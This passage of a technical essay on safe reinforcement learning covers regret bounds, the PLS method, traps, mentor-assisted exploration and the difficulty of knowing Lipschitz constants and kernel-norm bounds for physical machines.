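Suppose an agent chooses a motor command between 0 and 1, and the reward can be any function of the command. After a million trials, it knows something about at most a million commands. The reward for every other command could be anything, and a fatal command could lie between two that worked well. To learn about untried commands, the agent needs an assumption that links them to the ones it has tried.

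A Lipschitz constant lets the agent infer something about untried actions from nearby ones, but not much. Suppose the agent sets d quantities, each between 0 and 1, and the reward changes by at most about 1 per unit of distance. If the space is divided into cells of width r, the reward may be the same everywhere except in one cell, where it rises by about r. If the noise in the rewards has a standard deviation of about 1, the agent needs roughly 1/r² trials in a cell to notice the rise. There are (1/r)^d cells, so the search takes about (1/r)^(d+2) trials, and in almost every one the agent gets about r less than the best available reward.

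The regret over T trials therefore grows as T^((d+1)/(d+2)), and in the worst case no algorithm can achieve a slower rate. Ignoring constants, reducing the average regret per trial to 0.1 takes 10^(d+2) trials, which is 10,000 for d = 2 and 10^30 for d = 28. At a thousand trials per second, 10^30 trials would take about 30 billion billion years.

One response is to assume more structure than a Lipschitz constant, as regret bounds based on kernels and known features do. Another is to learn most of the policy from recorded data and tune only a few numbers on the machine. Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), an end-to-end method by Wachi and colleagues, tunes only two numbers.

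PLS first trains a constrained decision transformer (CDT), a network that predicts actions from the history of an episode, a target reward and a target cost. A user could set the target cost to the budget, but the actual cost exceeded the target in some tasks and stayed far below it in others. PLS therefore uses Gaussian processes to model how the actual reward and cost depend on the two targets. It starts from a pair of targets known to be safe, expands the set of safe pairs with a Lipschitz rule like SafeMDP's, and then looks for the safe pair with the highest reward.

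Wachi and colleagues compared seven methods on nine simulated robot tasks, with five runs per method. Only PLS kept the average cost within the limit in every task. Plain CDT, with the cost target set to the limit, exceeded it in two. In one of these, where a four-legged robot runs in a circle, PLS reduced the cost from 2.23 to 0.77 times the limit and the normalized reward from 0.47 to 0.41. In seven of the nine tasks, PLS had the highest reward among the methods that stayed within the limit.

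This is good evidence that two well-chosen numbers can correct a learned policy. However, the proof covers only the best pair of targets, not the best policy. If the network never learned a good manoeuvre from the recordings, changing the targets may not produce it. The safety guarantee also applies only after the data have been collected, so it does not cover crashes in the recordings.

### The first action

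An agent must always take some action, because even standing still counts as one. If it has no prior knowledge of the machine it controls, then for every first action it might take, there is a possible machine on which that action violates a safety constraint. Without prior knowledge, therefore, no algorithm can guarantee zero violations.

Choosing at random does not help much. Suppose a command can take any value between 0 and 1, and only one of 20 equal parts of that range is safe, but the agent does not know which. Whatever probabilities the agent assigns to the parts, at least one part gets 5% or less. If that part is the safe one, the first action is fatal at least 95% of the time.

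The premise that the agent knows nothing is the one to reject. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, argues that for any task a person can do, the necessary knowledge already exists. The difficulty is transferring it to the algorithm, either by writing it down formally or by letting a person take part in the learning. Safe seeds, backup policies and prior policies all supply such knowledge.

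PLS needs one pair of targets known to be safe. Wachi and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because a designer can choose low targets. But their results show that the actual cost can exceed the target, so a low target does not establish safety. Someone has to know how the policy behaves with the chosen pair before the first deployment.

### Traps

A trap is a state that permanently rules out good performance. It need not be unsafe, as with a rover stuck in a crater.

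Kosoy gives an example with two possible environments. In the first, action A earns a reward of 1 each time, while action B leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. If the agent tries A first with probability p, then over T steps it loses about (1 − p)T on average in the first environment and pT in the second. Any algorithm therefore has a regret of T/2 or more in at least one of them, which grows linearly with T.

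Many regret bounds avoid the problem of traps by assuming that there are none or that someone resets the agent after each episode. Others compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state. By that measure, an agent in a trap accumulates no further regret, because no action available there would earn more reward. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for such bounds in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

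*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) extends the warning to a weaker goal. Even an agent that only has to do as well as possible from wherever it ends up must eventually explore its way into a trap, if there is one. An agent that weighs the expected benefit of exploring against the risk can stop exploring and avoid the trap, but it may then miss a better policy.

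### Asking a mentor

The argument about traps assumes that the agent can learn what an action does only by taking it. Kosoy drops this premise by letting the agent delegate individual decisions to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best action with at least some small probability. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis still on the list, the advisor might take that action. Otherwise it delegates the decision.

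With a planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, the regret grows as the horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations as the horizon to the power 1/4. Ignoring constants, γ = 0.9999 gives a regret of 1,000 and 10 delegations over 10,000 steps. With 100 hypotheses, the constants multiply both figures by about 1,000, which makes the regret bound larger than the most the agent could lose. The proof requires finite sets of hypotheses, states and actions.

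In a continuous space, the agent can't ask a mentor about every state. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that if the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of steps, its probability of catastrophe can approach 1 even with a perfectly safe mentor. This holds even when the state is a single number between 0 and 1, there are two actions, and the agent knows the Lipschitz constant.

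Their construction divides the interval into sections in which the right action varies independently. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, the Lipschitz constant is 1, and the agent may ask 1,000 questions. The agent then asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. A wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, because the risk must fall to zero at the edges of each section. But the agent makes about 450,000 mistakes, so its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

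The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class with limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of states to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every combination. The VC dimension is 1 for the class of driving policies that brake when v²/D exceeds some threshold and otherwise coast. If the mentor brakes in one state, the agent can infer that the mentor would brake in every state with a higher v²/D. If the mentor coasts, the agent can infer the same action for every state with a lower v²/D. In the construction with independent sections, the VC dimension equals the number of sections.

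The agent must also be able to copy the mentor's action from a nearby state with an added risk of at most L times the distance between the states. Plaut and colleagues call this condition "local generalization". In the braking example, coasting at 9 m for another tenth of a second is safe up to about 5.8 m/s. If the mentor coasts right up to that speed, copying the action at an even slightly higher speed makes a crash unavoidable, so no finite L is large enough. A cautious mentor is easier to learn from. If it starts braking at 5.2 m/s, the agent has a margin of 0.6 m/s at that distance.

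*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. It proves that the agent's regret relative to the mentor and its number of questions can both grow sublinearly, even with infinitely many states, possible traps and no resets. The agent predicts what the mentor would do, but asks for help if the mentor has not already recommended that action in a state within distance ε of the current one. It also asks on a small, random share of steps to improve its predictions.

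For a state with n dimensions, both bounds grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. With n = 2 and a million steps, ε is 0.01 and the agent asks at random in 10% of steps. With n = 24, reducing random questions to 10% of steps would take a run of 10^50 steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear in high dimensions and suggest starting with recorded data.

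The theorem's conditions are hard to meet for a machine like the car. Limited VC dimension is enough only if chance spreads the next state over a range of possibilities, and a deterministic machine has only one possible next state. Random disturbances could solve that problem, but the 2025 version of local generalization also requires that copying the mentor's action from a nearby state barely changes the probabilities of the next states. Even then, where the mentor switches from coasting to braking, its actions in two almost identical states produce clearly different speeds, so no finite L satisfies this requirement.

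Plaut and colleagues allow any numerical description of the states, so one could choose a description that puts the two sides of the switch far apart. But constructing that description would require already knowing much of the mentor's policy. The theorem also covers only finitely many actions, although the set of states can be infinite. A person can't answer questions fast enough for a robot that chooses 50 actions per second, so such a robot would need another controller as its mentor.

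### Evidence that lies beyond the safe set

An agent with a safe starting policy and no mentor can still get stuck with that policy. Saligrama studies systems in which the actions that would reveal whether a better policy is safe use up the safety margin. A commitment is the first action that leaves no safe continuation under some plausible model, and the agent needs evidence from earlier actions to justify it. If those actions can provide only limited evidence, the agent may never have enough to justify committing.

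One example is a machine that runs at a power level u between 0 and 1 in each round and earns a reward of u. A healthy machine uses none of its thermal reserve, but a worn one uses u² per round from a reserve that starts at 2 and must not fall below 0. After each round, a sensor reads 0 on average if the machine is healthy and u if it is worn, with noise of standard deviation 1. Over 1,000 rounds, a healthy machine at full power earns 1,000. An agent that stays safe for either machine can earn at most about 45, by spreading the reserve evenly over all rounds.

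Evidence here is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models assign to the readings. A round at power u provides u²/2 units on average. The sum of all u² cannot exceed 2 before the agent commits, so it collects at most 1 unit on average, however it divides its tests. If the probability of damaging a worn machine must be at most one in a million, the agent needs about 13.8 units (the natural logarithm of a million) to reliably choose full power on a healthy one.

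Saligrama proves a lower bound on the regret caused by this shortage of evidence. With the numbers above, the agent can commit on a healthy machine in at most about 10% of runs, so it loses at least 860 of the 955 it could have gained. A longer run does not increase the available evidence, so regret grows linearly with the length of the run. The same happens in a linear control system with two actuators when the agent doesn't know which one drains a hidden reserve.

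SafeMDP and ActSafe guarantee only the best result achievable within the sets they can certify as safe by expansion. For systems like these, no algorithm that meets the same safety requirement could guarantee to match the performance of an agent that knows the true model.

The agent can overcome this obstacle if it can gather more evidence safely. If the reserve refills by 0.1 per round, safe tests can provide the required 13.8 units of evidence after about 256 rounds. A sensor that measures the remaining reserve directly, with the same noise, can also help. After one round at full power, a worn machine's reserve is permanently lower by 1, and fewer than 30 further readings at zero power provide enough evidence.

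Saligrama also proves a positive result for safe tests that the agent can repeat. In the example, a car starts each episode at the same distance from a wall, chooses its speed, brakes fully and measures its deceleration. Full braking is both the safe action and the test. The agent sets its speed using a cautious lower estimate of the brakes' strength, and its regret grows only as √(T log T). The theorem requires a single unknown number, a known direction in which estimates are cautious, and a return to a common state after each test, so it does not cover a robot with many unknown quantities and no reset.

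Partial evidence can still be useful. In another of Saligrama's simulations, one of eight components had a fault, and the agent had 36 rounds to look for it. It usually couldn't identify the component, but it narrowed the list to 3.6 candidates on average. The agent earned a reward of 0.39 per round. A controller that guarded all eight components earned 0.16, and a controller given the fault's location earned 1.

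The lower bound also depends on how the designers define safety. It assumes that the probability of any violation must stay below a small limit under every plausible model. A budget that allows some violations need not impose this limit, so the agent may be able to use part of the budget on the test that settles the question. Such a budget is unacceptable for a machine that a single violation would destroy.

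### Constants that data cannot confirm

Wendl and colleagues assume that the Lipschitz constants and the kernel-norm bound B are known, but in practice someone has to guess them or estimate them from data.

An unknown constant is manageable when every test measures it directly. Suppose the brakes slow the car at 2 m/s² and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s². After 100 measurements, the average has a standard error of 0.03 m/s². If the agent approaches the wall at the highest speed that this average permits, it will be too fast half the time. More data reduce how far the agent exceeds the safe speed, but not how often. Saligrama gives a formula for the probability of at least one violation when the agent updates the average after every approach. For ten approaches, the probability is 82%.

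A margin solves this problem. To limit the risk of a single approach to 0.1%, the agent subtracts 3.09 standard errors, or about 0.093 m/s², from the average. If the average is exactly 2 m/s², the margin lowers the agent's speed at 9 m from 6 to 5.86 m/s. A guarantee for the whole run needs a somewhat larger margin.

A Lipschitz constant is hard to estimate because it is the steepest slope anywhere in the space, including regions the agent has not visited. With exact measurements, the steepest slope between any two measured points cannot exceed the true constant, and it may be far below it. Suppose the agent measures a safety value of 0.9 at points 0.1 apart, so it estimates the constant as 0. If the true constant is 10, the value could fall to 0.4 halfway between two measurements, below a safety threshold of 0.5. Measuring at more closely spaced points rules out wider dips, but narrower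 ones could still lie between measurements.

An agent that uses too large a constant L explores safely but slowly. Doubling L halves the distance over which a measurement certifies neighbouring points, so covering the same volume in six dimensions takes about 64 times as many measurements.

Measurements can also show that an assumed bound B on a function's kernel norm is too small, but not that it is large enough. For exact measurements y and the matrix K of kernel values between the measured points, the norm is at least √(yᵀK⁻¹y). If two points have a kernel value of 0.9 with each other and 1 with themselves, and the measurements are 1 and −1, the norm is at least 4.47. This rules out B = 3 but does not confirm B = 5, because the function could have a sharp bump between the two points. If B is too small, the confidence intervals can be too narrow to contain the true outcome.

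Some algorithms don't need the constant L as an input. For example, Plaut and colleagues' agent decides whether a state is unfamiliar without knowing L, but the bound on its risk is proportional to L. If L is ten times as large as expected, so is the bound, and in two dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors, the agent needs about 100,000 times as many steps to reduce the bound to its expected value. The user knows that the risk approaches the mentor's as the number of steps grows, but can't calculate the risk for a particular run.

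PLS has a related problem because its expansion rule requires a numerical value for the Lipschitz constant. Wachi and colleagues call their Lipschitz assumption mild because many common kernels satisfy it automatically, but a kernel can ensure that a constant exists without providing its value. They also acknowledge that an accurate Gaussian process is not always feasible and that a few unsafe deployments may occur.

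Physical limits can give engineers a bound they have reason to trust. A car's weight and tested minimum braking force give a lower bound on its deceleration, as long as the road matches the test conditions. Such limits are harder to find for a walking robot, because its speed changes almost instantly when a foot strikes the ground. A Lipschitz constant large enough to cover the impact would make the agent extremely cautious everywhere else.
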